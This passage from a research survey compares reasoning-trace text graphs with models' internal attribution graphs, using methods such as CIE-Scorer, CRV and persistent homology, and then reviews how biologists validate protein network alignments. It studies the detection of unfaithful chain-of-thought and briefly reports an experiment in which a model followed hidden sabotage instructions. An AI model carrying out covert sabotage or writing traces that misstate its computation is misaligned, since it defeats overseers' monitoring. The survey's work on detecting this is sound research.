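CIE-Scorer scores best in every column, though its lead in F1 is only 1.4 to 4.2 points. Most of the baselines, such as a language model that judges the text, do not learn from the labels. The main exception is Zhao and colleagues' circuit classifier, which ran out of memory on LogicQA and HLE-Bio.

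The paper has an inconsistency in these figures. Its table of ablations, which are tests with one part of the method removed, gives 78.0 and 79.7 for AQuA, and 77.0 and 72.2 for HLE-Bio, nearly the reverse of the main results. The F1 gains stated in the text agree with the main results, so the ablation table probably has the two labels the wrong way round. Averages over the four datasets avoid the problem:

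| Version | Average accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Without arrows for sentence order | 70.5 | 62.0 |
| Without arrows for similarity | 70.3 | 64.3 |
| Without the graph neural network | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| Tokens selected by replacement only | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| Tokens selected by uncertainty only | 65.5 | 58.1 |

Every part helps, but removing the similarity arrows best shows how much structure contributes. Without them, both graphs are the same chain of sentences. If each sentence is matched to itself, the structural part of the distance is 0, leaving only the difference between the lists of numbers. This version still classifies 70% of traces correctly, so differences in structure seem to add about 5 points of accuracy to a detector that works mainly by comparing sentences one at a time.

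Shen and colleagues also looked at two types of unfaithful trace. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already settled on. In a spurious chain, each step looks sensible but the steps don't connect the question to the answer. Post-hoc reasoning had a correlation of 0.58 with the feature part of the distance and 0.22 with the structural part. For spurious chains, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.61. This is the best evidence that the structural part measures something of its own, because the training loss distinguishes only faithful from unfaithful traces. However, the formulas printed for the two parts leave out the matching, so it is not clear exactly what the researchers calculated.

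A detector trained on one subject should work on others if the distance measures a general mismatch between text and computation. Shen and colleagues tested this by dividing the F1 of a detector trained on another dataset by the F1 of one trained on the target dataset. On LogicQA, this ratio was 0.91 for the detector trained on TruthfulQA and 1.04 for the one trained on HLE-Bio. Most of the ratios that involved AQuA, a mathematics dataset, were below 0.5. With AQuA as the target, a ratio of 0.5 means an F1 of about 36%, close to the 37% that a random classifier gets. Training on other subjects therefore helps the detector little with mathematics, the subject closest to the pen problem.

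### What the distance compares

CIE-Scorer's results show that a model's internal states and circuits help predict the labels. The results are much weaker evidence that the dependencies in the text match those in the computation, because neither of CIE-Scorer's graphs records dependencies.

In the pen problem, the rule would draw 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4 in both graphs, whatever the model had done. Both graphs would therefore have an arrow from the £24 to "The discount is £5", even though the text does not present the £24 as support for that sentence. All other arrows represent similarity, so two sentences that do the same kind of sum would get a strong arrow between them even if neither used the other's result.

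The external graph's nodes come from the model's internal states rather than directly from the text, so the comparison is between two measurements of the model's internals. Those states reflect the wording of the sentences, but nobody has read the text to decide which step supports which. As Shen and colleagues describe the tracing for the internal graph, its input is the question and a single sentence, and the source features all belong to selected tokens of that sentence. No circuit therefore includes the influence of one step on another, which the arrows of a computation graph should show.

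Training on the labels also makes a small distance harder to interpret. Faithful traces had the smallest average distance on all four datasets, but the loss function favours that result. The internal states contain information about a trace's wording, so the two networks could learn to recognise wording typical of unfaithful traces and assign larger distances between their graphs. A classifier trained on the layer-15 states alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from those states, but the paper does not report one.

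Shen and colleagues defend the shared rule by arguing that any difference between the graphs must then come from the reasoning and not from how the researcher drew them. This is an advantage over comparing a hand-drawn text graph with a thresholded attribution graph, where the difference in method alone can produce a mismatch. But a shared rule can also create agreement, as it does here by giving both graphs the same chain. Shen and colleagues can also cite their ablations, in which performance fell whenever they removed a type of arrow. However, the arrows for order can improve detection without representing any dependency, for example by discouraging the solver from matching sentences out of order.

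The solver can match a sentence in one graph to any sentence in the other, although both graphs have one node per sentence and the right partners are known. Shen and colleagues show the matchings for two traces, one faithful and one unfaithful. Most of the mass stays with the corresponding sentence in the faithful trace, but it spreads to other sentences in the unfaithful one. The solver spreads the mass because this lowers the distance, so the unfaithful trace gets a better score than it would if each sentence were matched to its known partner.

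An untrained comparison with a fixed matching would test the dependency claim more directly. It would take the text graph from annotators and the computation graph from measured influence between sentences, match each sentence in one graph to the same sentence in the other, and use the labels only to check the result. It might well detect fewer unfaithful traces than CIE-Scorer does. But if its distances were still larger for unfaithful traces, training on the labels could not explain the difference.

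### Distances between two circuits

Researchers have also used optimal transport to compare two computations with each other. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct one pattern of logical inference in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, without disturbing others. For each pattern, they found the circuit of connections inside the model that most affected the answer, and gave each connection a share of mass in proportion to its effect. The distance between two circuits is the least total work needed to turn one distribution of mass into the other, where the work of moving mass between two connections can depend, for example, on how many layers apart they are.

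This score is a Wasserstein distance between connections, so it doesn't require matching nodes. Its advantage over counting shared edges is that it gives partial credit for near misses. Two circuits that do similar work in neighbouring layers may have no connections in common, so their overlap score is zero, but the transport distance between them can still be small.

Lei and colleagues retrained the model on one pattern and measured how much its accuracy on the other changed. The further apart two circuits were, the less the accuracy changed, which links distances between circuits to a separately measured change in the model's behaviour. They found the same relationship when they measured distance by weighted overlap or by edit distance, so the result does not show that transport is the better measure.

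## Scores based on overall shape

Scores based on overall shape don't need a matching between nodes, unlike transport distances and counts of shared arrows. The researcher describes each graph separately with a few numbers, such as the length of its longest path, and then compares the numbers. This works even if one graph has ten nodes and the other has thousands. But relabelling the nodes doesn't change the numbers, so these scores can support only the shape claim.

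### What each score keeps

The simplest scores are summary statistics. Density is the number of arrows divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, and depth is the number of arrows in the longest path. Centrality measures how important a node's position is. One version, betweenness, counts the shortest paths that pass through the node. In the pen problem, the node in the middle of the two-arrow chain is "£24" in the text graph but "The discount is £5" in graph B. The highest betweenness is the same in both graphs, so a summary that records only the highest value misses the difference.

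Graphlets are small subgraphs of a few nodes. To count them, a program takes every set of, say, three nodes and records the pattern of arrows among them. The four steps of the pen problem give four such sets. In the text graph, two sets contain a single arrow, one contains a chain (1→2→4), and one contains a merge, where two arrows meet (2→4 and 3→4). Graph B has the same counts. Graphlet counts capture local patterns but not how those patterns fit together.

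The Laplacian spectrum describes the whole graph at once. It is the list of eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix *L* = *D* − *A*, where *A* has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and *D* has the number of edges at each node along its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of separate pieces in the graph, and the eigenvalues add up to twice the number of edges. The usual version ignores direction, so the text graph has the same spectrum as the plain chain 1→2→3→4. In larger graphs, even different undirected shapes can have the same spectrum.

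Topological scores count pieces and loops. When edge directions are ignored, the number of independent loops equals the number of edges minus nodes plus pieces. A loop appears, for example, if the pen count affects the answer both directly and through the £24, so a loop does not mean that the reasoning is circular.

Four steps in a fixed order allow six forward arrows, so there are 64 possible graphs. The last column of the table shows how many of the 64 have the same value as the text graph.

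| Score | Text graph and B | C (every forward arrow) | D (idle discount step) | Graphs with the text's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 20 |
| Depth | 2 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Three-node graphlets | 2 single arrows, 1 chain, 1 merge | 4 triangles | 2 single arrows, 1 chain, 1 empty | 3 |
| Laplacian spectrum | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 12 |
| Independent loops | 0 | 3 | 0 | 38 |

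Every score distinguishes C from the text graph, but none distinguishes B from it. Graphlet counts discard the least information here, because the three graphs with the same counts are exactly those with the text graph's shape. The loop count discards the most, because it is the same for the text graph, D, and even a graph with no arrows.

A mistaken arrow also affects some scores more than others. In a ten-step graph, one extra arrow changes the density by about 0.01 and the pattern in 8 of the 120 three-node sets. An extra edge raises the sum of the Laplacian eigenvalues by exactly 2. Depth is much less stable, because one false arrow can join two long chains and nearly double the depth.

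### Persistent homology

These scores describe a graph at one threshold. Persistent homology instead tracks connected pieces and loops as the threshold changes. In the earlier example of pooled influences, as the threshold falls from 1, steps 1 and 2 join at 0.6, step 4 joins them at 0.5, and step 3 joins at 0.3. At 0.25, the arrow 1→4 closes a loop.

A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with the threshold at which it appears (its birth) on one axis and the threshold at which it disappears (its death) on the other. To compare two diagrams, a program pairs their points so that the points move as little as possible. A point with no partner moves to the diagonal, where birth equals death. The bottleneck distance is the largest move in the best pairing, and the Wasserstein distance combines all the moves. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent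 Homology* (2026) uses Wasserstein distances to measure how much the shape of a model's internal states changes between successive checkpoints.

The advantage of these distances is stability. If noise changes every weight by at most 0.05, no point has to move more than 0.05. A loop count at a fixed threshold of 0.28 has no such guarantee, because it would jump from 0 to 1 if the weight of 1→4 rose from 0.25 to 0.3. But the guarantee covers only errors in the weights, so the diagram can change by any amount if an annotator divides the trace into different steps.

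The result also depends on whether the program fills in triangles. Many applications use a Vietoris–Rips complex, which connects every pair of points closer than some distance and fills in every group whose members are all connected to each other. In graph C, every step is connected to every other, so the program would fill in all the triangles and the three loops would disappear. C would then have one piece and no holes, like the text graph.

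### Detecting errors from the shape of a computation

The best-developed shape-based method is Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), the error classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on the attribution graphs of individual reasoning steps. It uses three groups of features:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the top output token and the model's uncertainty about that token.
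- Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are, and how they spread across the layers.
- Topological statistics include density, centrality, the number of separate pieces, and the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems. A language model judged whether each step was right. For the two synthetic datasets, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. They discarded everything after the first error in a trace, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number. The table shows the percentage of the time that the classifier rated a wrong step as more likely to be wrong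 than a right one, where guessing would give 50.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best rival method | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

CRV beats every competing method when it is trained and tested on the same kind of problem, but it transfers poorly to other kinds. A classifier trained on logic does worse than guessing on word problems, so errors do not seem to have one characteristic shape. Training on all three datasets mostly restores performance, which suggests that CRV learns a separate pattern for each kind of task.

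Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong. When set to catch 95% of the errors, CRV also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would find 114 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

Most of CRV's success does not require knowing how the nodes connect, even though CRV is described as a structural method. Removing the topological statistics lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, removing the global statistics lowered it to 89.6, and removing the node statistics lowered it to 88.3. The groups overlap, so these drops may understate what each group can do alone.

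Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by intervening on the model. For the expression 7×((5+9)+7), the model had calculated 5+9=14 and then wrongly multiplied 14 by 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected a misread minus sign by strengthening a multiplication feature. These two cases show that individual features can cause errors, but not that a graph's shape does, because the researchers chose each feature for its meaning and changed its activation rather than the pattern of connections.

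Shen and colleagues tested CRV on labels for faithfulness instead of correctness. CRV was 68% accurate on questions about common misconceptions and 63% accurate on algebra problems, well below their own detector. On algebra, a language model that read only the text reached 74%. The shape of the computation therefore carries some information about these labels, but on algebra it was less useful than the wording of the trace.

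### Attribution graphs in retrieval-augmented answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, asked why models still give wrong answers when the documents contain the right one. They built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B on 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions that require combining facts. They pooled the features by token, so the nodes were words in the question, the documents and the answer.

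Correct answers had deeper and denser graphs, with fewer sets of three nodes that had no links between them. Influence within these graphs was also less concentrated on a single node, as measured by PageRank, which rates a node highly if other highly rated nodes point to it. The graphs also contained more merges, which Guo and colleagues define as two nodes pointing to a third but later interpret as the reverse, one node sending information to several others. The definition is more likely to match what they counted.

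The researchers then trained a graph classifier on these properties and the weights of the arrows. On average, its accuracy was about 11.5% higher than that of asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They describe the classifier as a detector of unfaithful answers, but its labels are based only on whether another language model judged the answer correct. The test also lacks a baseline that uses only the size of the graph, even though longer questions or answers could change both density and depth.

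Guo and colleagues then intervened on the model's attention. They had found that, in wrong answers, the words of the question influenced one another less in early layers, and the question had more influence on answer words that came from the documents. They therefore strengthened attention within the question, weakened early attention to the documents, and strengthened the link between the question and the model's own text in later layers. On 667 questions with a mixture of useful and distracting documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is evidence that the flow of information between question and documents affects accuracy, but it does not test depth or density, because the researchers did not set out to change either.

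Errors do not always produce such a difference. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by refining a whole passage over many rounds instead of producing one token at a time. On puzzles with a known chain of facts, attribution was concentrated on the correct chain about equally whether the model succeeded or failed. The study measures where the influence falls, not its overall shape, but it shows that a model can rely on the right facts and still answer wrongly.

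### Shape scores for text alone

Other researchers look for signs of good reasoning in the text. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* turns traces into text graphs and trains a graph neural network to predict whether the final answer is correct. The network receives the position of each step and the types of arrows, but none of the words. On graduate-level science questions, it was right 65–71% of the time for three models, compared with 58–66% for a predictor that used only length. A simpler predictor based on node and arrow counts, density and degree did worse than length alone. Shape therefore improved on length only when the predictor could use the detailed arrangement of the steps.

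The same graphs were almost no use for finding which individual steps contained errors. The network correctly identified only 8% of the steps labelled as hallucinated, compared with about two thirds of the redundant ones. This makes sense, because a step can contain a false statement and still connect normally to its neighbours.

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026) convert each step of a trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat the list as a point in space. Their main analysis uses persistent homology to describe how the points cluster and form loops, rather than drawing arrows between steps. They tested eight models on 180 competition mathematics problems and measured a trace's quality by how well its steps lined up with an expert's solution.

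The topological features explained 24% of the variation in this measure on average, compared with 6% for ordinary graph statistics. There were many more topological features, which makes a good fit easier, and correcting for this lowered the figures to 11% and 3%. Topology still explained more, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The features and the quality measure also come from the same numerical representations of the steps, which could account for some of the correlation. Tan and colleagues warn that representing or dividing the steps differently can create or remove loops without any change in the logic.

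It is unclear whether better reasoning should have more loops or fewer. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting methods that produce chains, trees or graphs of reasoning. On school arithmetic, accuracy rose from 67% for chains to 76% for trees and 79% for graphs, while the average number of loops rose from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70. But among successful attempts, the path to the final answer tended to have fewer loops. The first result may reflect the benefit of exploring more options, and the researchers also added each method's planned structure to the points before looking for loops.

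### Comparing a text with shuffled versions of itself

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, use the words themselves instead of numerical representations of meaning. Their program removes common words, then reads the text one sentence at a time. It connects two words if they appear in the same sentence, and fills in a triangle if three do.

In Kapulkin and Kershaw's example, one sentence of a proof mentions "odd" and "square", the next "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The three words form a loop with a hole in the middle. The fourth sentence uses all three together and fills the hole, so the hole's lifetime is one sentence. The total persistence of a text is the sum of the lifetimes of all such holes. They hypothesize that good reasoning soon brings related ideas together, so its holes should be few and brief.

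Total persistence also depends on the length and vocabulary of the text, so they divide it by what shuffled text would give:

normalised persistence = total persistence of the text / average total persistence of 200 shuffled versions

The program makes a shuffled version by rearranging the sentence lengths and then distributing the words at random among the sentences. A value below 1 means the text has simpler topology than its shuffled versions.

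Kapulkin and Kershaw first compared 24 texts from each of four genres. The median was 0.54 for mathematics, 0.67 for argumentative philosophy, 0.73 for history and 0.87 for short stories. This fits the hypothesis, but even the median for stories is below 1, so a low value is not specific to reasoning. Any coherent text tends to use related words together, and shuffling separates them. Genres also differ in style, and the method treats "integer" and "integers" as different words.

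They then measured the first 100 sentences of reasoning traces from 48 open models on 30 competition mathematics problems. More capable models tended to have simpler traces, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between normalised persistence and a general index of capability. In 69% of pairs of models from the same developer, the stronger model had the simpler traces. This makes differences in developers' writing styles a less likely explanation, though newer models may also write differently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their reasoning. Because these comparisons are between models, they do not establish that a model's correct traces are simpler than its incorrect ones.

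In two further tests, human mathematics papers had simpler topology than papers written by an OpenAI model in 126 of 135 pairs, and one model's traces were simpler in 19 of 26 tasks when it was not also instructed to carry out secret sabotage. The sabotage instructions gave the model a second topic to write about, which might raise the score even without deception. Testing the model with two honest tasks would help separate the effect of deception from the effect of a second topic.

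### What a comparison of two shapes would require

Most of these studies predict correctness or quality from a single graph. Kapulkin and Kershaw instead compare each text with shuffled versions of itself. None of the studies compares a trace with the computation behind it, so they don't test whether the two have the same shape. A model could produce a well-organised trace while computing the answer in an equally well-organised but different way.

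A two-sided comparison needs independently drawn text and computation graphs for the same trace, and scores that mean the same thing for both. Density is a poor choice when the graphs differ in size. If nodes average 1.5 incoming arrows, density is 0.17 in a ten-node graph but only 0.003 in a graph with 456 nodes. The number of arrows per node, or the ratio of chains to merges, would be easier to compare. Weights also need a common scale. If all the text graph's arrows have a weight of 1 and the measured influences in the computation graph range from 0.25 to 0.6, the two graphs will have different persistence diagrams even if their arrows are identical.

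The same method can give different results on text and internal states. In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) divided 64 attempts at each problem into passages of 256 tokens and linked passages in which similar sets of neurons were most active. When they linked passages by meaning instead and kept the rest of the method fixed, only 21 of 954 combinations of problem and model produced a usable graph. These links represent similarity, not dependency, and other settings might suit text better. But a mismatch between a graph built from text and one built from neuron activity could come entirely from the choice of representation.

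Good reasoning may also have a different shape in the text graph than in the computation graph. In Guo and colleagues' study, merges were more common in the computation graphs of correct answers. In the text graphs of science questions, however, steps that combined many earlier ones were associated with wrong answers. The models and tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a faithful trace has the same shape statistics as its computation.

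Shape scores are most useful when the graphs differ greatly in size and nobody knows how to match their nodes, as with a ten-step trace and an attribution graph of several hundred features. The researcher still has to allow for the difference in detail, because one written step may correspond to a long chain of features. The attribution graph's depth would then depend on how finely the transcoder divides the computation as well as on how the reasoning is organised.

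Shape scores can also screen for mismatches when both graphs have the same steps as nodes. If two graphs have identical arrows, all their shape scores must be identical, so a large difference rules out a close match. The number of arrows alone rules out C, for example, and a program can compare arrow counts for thousands of traces almost instantly. B would pass every such check, so the remaining traces still need a comparison that matches each step in one graph to the same step in the other.

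## How biologists tested network-alignment scores without knowing the true alignment

Biologists who align protein networks rarely know the correct matching, so they had to find other ways to test whether a high EC, ICS or S3 score means the matching is right.

### Protein networks and why biologists align them

Proteins do much of their work in a cell by binding to one another. In a protein-interaction network, each node is a protein and each edge joins two proteins that interact. Some experiments test whether two proteins bind directly, while others pull one protein out of the cell and identify the proteins that come out with it.

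Aligning two networks means matching the proteins of one species with those of another. Local alignment looks for small regions that match closely, and global alignment matches as much of the two networks as possible. Faisal, Meng and colleagues (2015), in *The post-genomic era of biological network alignment*, use human ageing to show why this is useful. People live too long for most experiments on ageing, and many others would be unethical, so biologists study yeast, flies and worms and look for the human proteins that do the same jobs. They usually compare the proteins' sequences (the order of their building blocks), but this finds no human counterpart for about 20% of the ageing-related genes in these species. Network alignment might find one if a human protein has the same kinds of interaction partners as the yeast protein.

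The true matching is mostly unknown because nobody observed the evolution that separated the species. A one-to-one matching may not even exist, since genes duplicate and disappear, leaving a yeast protein with several human counterparts or none. The networks are also incomplete. The mouse network in BioGRID, a public database of interactions, grew from 528 proteins in April 2010 to 6,777 in August 2018. A missing interaction can hide a correct match. If three proteins all interact with one another in both species, but experiments have missed one interaction in one species, the correct matching pairs a triangle with a chain.

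### Noisy copies and node correctness

To get a case with a known answer, biologists align a network with an altered copy of itself. Crawford and colleagues started with a high-confidence yeast network of 1,004 proteins and 8,323 interactions. They made five copies by adding low-confidence interactions from the same data, from 5% to 25% of the original number. The correct partner of each protein is itself, so they could calculate

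node correctness = proteins matched to their correct partner / proteins in the smaller network

An aligner (a program that aligns networks) that matches 753 of the 1,004 proteins to themselves has a node correctness of 75%.

Many aligners have two parts. A similarity measure rates how alike the surroundings of two proteins are, and a search method uses the ratings to build a matching. New aligners often change both, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Crawford and colleagues therefore swapped the parts of two leading aligners, MI-GRAAL and GHOST. MI-GRAAL's measure counts the graphlets of up to five nodes that each protein belongs to, while GHOST's compares the Laplacian spectra of the proteins' neighbourhoods. Both search methods start from a very similar pair and work outwards, but GHOST's also takes into account how well the new pairs fit together. They could test only three of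 the four combinations, because GHOST's software could not use MI-GRAAL's measure.

With the same search method and the best settings for each measure, MI-GRAAL's measure did as well as GHOST's or slightly better. When the researchers pooled the results from all settings, GHOST's measure did slightly better. With the same measure, GHOST's search always did better than MI-GRAAL's on the noisy copies. GHOST's developers had reported that it slightly outperformed MI-GRAAL, and this advantage seems to have come from its search rather than its measure.

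When biologists know the correct matching, they can also score it. If it scores higher than the aligner's matching, the search failed. If it scores lower, the scoring method is flawed, because even a perfect search would have returned a wrong matching.

### Why success on noisy copies may not carry over

The noisy copies are easier to align than the networks of real species. Every protein has exactly one correct partner. The copies also only gain interactions, so the original network is an exact subgraph of each one. Under the correct matching, EC is therefore 1 at every noise level, and S3 is still 0.8 at 25% noise. The networks of two real species differ by missing interactions as well as extra ones, so the correct matching between them could score much lower.

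On the noisy copies, Crawford and colleagues found that the structural scores had correlations of at least 0.8 with node correctness and with measures of shared function. When they aligned the networks of different species (yeast, fly, worm and human), the correlations with shared function were at most 0.2. GHOST's search also lost its advantage, and MI-GRAAL's did as well or better. The researchers suggest that this may be because the two sets of networks came from different types of experiment.

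Gu and Milenković (2019), in *Data-driven network alignment*, used a harder test that also removes edges. They generated random networks with 1,000 nodes and 6,000 edges, then deleted some edges and added the same number elsewhere. When they changed 25% of the edges, correct partners had only slightly more similar surroundings than other pairs did. This was true for three similarity measures, including those of MI-GRAAL's family and GHOST.

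This result applies to similarity between individual nodes, not to edge scores. After a 25% change, the correct matching still preserves about 4,500 of the 6,000 edges, which gives an S3 of about 0.6. A random matching would preserve about 72 edges, for an S3 of about 0.006. The edge score can still identify the correct matching as a whole, but an aligner that relies on similarity between nodes may never find it.

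Biologists can also get a known true alignment by simulating evolution, which produces differences more like those between species. Benchmarks such as NAPAbench start from an ancestral network, grow descendant networks from it separately, and record which proteins share an ancestor. *Pairwise Biological Network Alignment Based on Discrete Bat Algorithm* (Chen, Zhang and Xia, 2021) tests its aligner, BatAlign, on the second version of NAPAbench. The benchmark has three growth models. Two copy a protein together with its interactions and then change some of those interactions, as can happen after a gene duplicates. The third, crystal growth, attaches new proteins to existing groups.

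BatAlign's rank depended on the model of evolution used in the simulations. Its S3 was higher than the aligner NETAL's under one duplication model but lower under the other two models. Its rank for shared function also changed on real networks, where it beat two aligners that had mostly done better in the simulations. How well a simulated benchmark predicts performance on real networks therefore depends on its model of evolution, and researchers should check whether the ranking of methods holds under several models.

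### Shared functions as outside evidence

For real species, biologists usually check whether matched proteins do the same job. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a standard vocabulary for describing what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. A record that assigns a GO term to a protein is called an annotation. Among matched pairs in which both proteins had annotations, Crawford and colleagues calculated the percentage that shared at least one term.

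This check can be circular. Suppose a database gives a mouse protein the term "DNA repair" because its sequence resembles that of a human repair protein. An aligner that uses sequences then matches the two proteins for the same reason. Both the term and the match come from the same sequence similarity, so the shared term doesn't independently confirm the match.

Each annotation has an evidence code that records its source, so researchers can remove annotations inferred from sequence. Gu and Milenković kept only annotations with one of six codes for experimental evidence. Jin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-only Local Network Alignment, Part 2. DijSLA*, instead excluded annotations with any of eight codes that could involve sequence, including annotations that curators had checked by hand. The choice of codes can change the result. When Crawford and colleagues scored alignments between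 species with all annotations and then with only the experimental ones, the two scores were only weakly correlated.

Some terms are so general that two proteins sharing one means little. *Supervised biological network alignment with graph neural networks* mainly uses terms that apply to between 10 and 100 genes. But a general term can be informative if an alignment matches many more of its proteins than chance would. The aligner may have matched the right regions of the networks, even if it mismatched individual proteins within them.

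Removing sequence-based annotations is not enough if the aligner uses GO terms directly. *Ten practical tips and tricks to improve the effectiveness of biological network* recommends guiding alignments with known evolutionary relationships and functional annotations. This may well produce better alignments, but the terms that guided an alignment can't also be used to show that it is right, so researchers need to hold some evidence back for testing.

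Jin and colleagues aligned human proteins with those of seven other species, using only networks from April 2010. When only one protein in a matched pair had a Gene Ontology (GO) term, they predicted that the other had it too. They discarded any prediction already in the 2010 database, whatever the type of evidence, and checked the rest against the April 2020 database. *New GO-based measures in multiple network alignment* uses the same approach with annotations from March 2023.

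This is a strong test because a later annotation can't have influenced the alignment, but it isn't completely independent of the networks. Jin and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the later annotation was based on a physical interaction between proteins, and the networks' edges are also based on interactions. The proteins that biologists study most are also likely to have more known interactions in 2010 and more new annotations by 2020.

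### Exact p-values for shared terms

Even with independent annotations, some matched proteins will share terms by chance. In *Exact p-values for global network alignments via combinatorial analysis of shared GO* (2020), Hayes calculated how many to expect. Suppose a term applies to *a* proteins in the smaller network and *b* of the *n* proteins in the larger one. If a random matching gives every protein in the smaller network a different partner, the probability that exactly *k* pairs share the term is

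P(*k*) = C(*b*, *k*) × C(*n* − *b*, *a* − *k*) / C(*n*, *a*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. Hayes uses a longer formula that counts the possible alignments directly, but it gives the same probabilities. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many shared pairs as the alignment has. For example, if the term applies to two proteins in each network and the larger network has ten proteins, a random matching pairs both with probability 1/45, or about 2%.

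Hayes checked the formula against 22.4 billion random alignments of real networks, and any differences were consistent with sampling noise.

The formula treats one term at a time. All of the more than 30 alignment methods that Hayes surveyed had instead used measures that score each matched pair and then average over the pairs, which can be misleading. In an invented example, a network of 1,000 proteins is aligned with itself. 900 of the proteins share one term, and each of the other 100 has a unique term. A random alignment matches about 810 of the 900 with proteins that also have the shared term, so its average score is about 0.81.

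| Alignment | Common-term pairs | Rare-term pairs | Average score | Hayes's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 820 | 0 | 0.82 | about 10^-3 |
| Second | 810 | 10 | 0.82 | about 10^-31 |

The second alignment is far less likely to be due to chance, because each rare protein has only one correct partner among 1,000. But 10^-31 exaggerates the difference. It comes mainly from multiplying the probabilities for ten particular terms, when any ten of the 100 would have been equally strong evidence. The probability of at least ten matches among the rare proteins is still only about 10^-17.

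Real GO terms also overlap in meaning, so multiplying their p-values does not give a valid combined p-value. Hayes used an approximate method that accounts for correlations between the terms, and applied it to alignments that an earlier study had scored by average Resnik score. This score is higher when the terms two proteins share are more specific. It is about 2 to 3 for random alignments and about 12 for perfect ones. The best two alignments of rat and worm had similar Resnik scores, 4.42 and 3.80, but their p-values were about 10^-292 and 10^-77.

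An alignment can have a tiny p-value and still be poor. One alignment of yeast and human had a p-value below 10^-323 but a Resnik score of only 3.01, about what a random alignment scores. With thousands of proteins, a slight excess of shared terms is enough to rule out chance, even if most of the matches are wrong. The p-value is more useful for comparing alignments. In the published version of *Exact p-values for global network alignments via combinatorial analysis of shared GO*, alignments with smaller p-values better predicted annotations that appeared over the following decade.

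### Why S3 replaced EC and ICS

The weaknesses of EC and ICS matter in practice because an aligner can raise either score without finding a better alignment. Kazemi and colleagues note that it can raise EC by matching sparse regions of the smaller network to dense regions of the larger one. Matching dense regions to sparse ones raises ICS. If an aligner matches ten proteins that all interact with one another to a ring of ten, the reverse of the earlier example, ICS is a perfect 1 even though the matching loses 35 of the smaller network's 45 edges. Crawford and colleagues criticise Clark and Kalita's earlier survey for using ICS to compare the structural quality of aligners.

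Neither trick works on S3. *Quantum Optimisation for Protein-Protein Interaction Network Alignment* (2026) still uses S3 as its main structural score, but also reports what fraction of the smaller network has a match, because an aligner can improve its scores by matching fewer nodes. When Jin and colleagues aligned the yeast and human networks, an aligner called GASOLINE had an S3 of 0.84, but its largest alignment contained only 16 pairs of proteins on average. Their own aligner, DijSLA, matched 4,768 pairs at its looser setting, with an S3 of 0.07. Anyone who looked only at S3 would prefer GASOLINE, although it left almost all of the yeast network unmatched.

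### High structural scores with poor functional matches

S3 is a better measure of shared structure than EC or ICS, but shared structure may not be what biologists want to find. When Chen, Zhang and Xia aligned real networks, NETAL, which uses only network structure, had the best S3 of the aligners they tested but a very low score for shared functions. *AligNet* (Alcalá, Alberich and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off in earlier comparisons. Alignments guided only by structure preserved many interactions but matched proteins with different functions, while alignments guided only by sequence did the reverse.

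The trade-off also appears between local and global alignment. According to Gu and Milenković, a comparison by Meng, Striegel and Milenković found that local methods generally matched functions better and global methods generally matched structure better. Neither type usually matched functions well.

Part of the difference comes from which matches each type of method allows. When a region occurs once in one species and twice in another because its genes duplicated, local alignment can match the single region to both copies, but a one-to-one global alignment can match it to only one. The two types are also hard to compare fairly. Faisal and colleagues point out that measures of preserved edges generally assume one partner per protein, so it is unclear how to apply them to local methods that allow several. Jin and colleagues go further, arguing that local and global alignment are different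 problems that researchers should not compare directly.

### Do proteins with similar surroundings share functions?

Gu and Milenković tested the assumption behind most of these aligners that proteins with similar positions in their networks tend to have similar functions. They compared pairs of yeast and human proteins, counting a pair as functionally related if the proteins shared at least one experimentally supported term for a biological process, and as unrelated if they shared no terms at all. They measured structural similarity with graphlets and called a pair similar if it scored at least 0.85.

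| | Functionally related pairs | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network surroundings | 28% | 14% |
| Similar sequences | 63% | 53% |
| Both | 18% | 8% |

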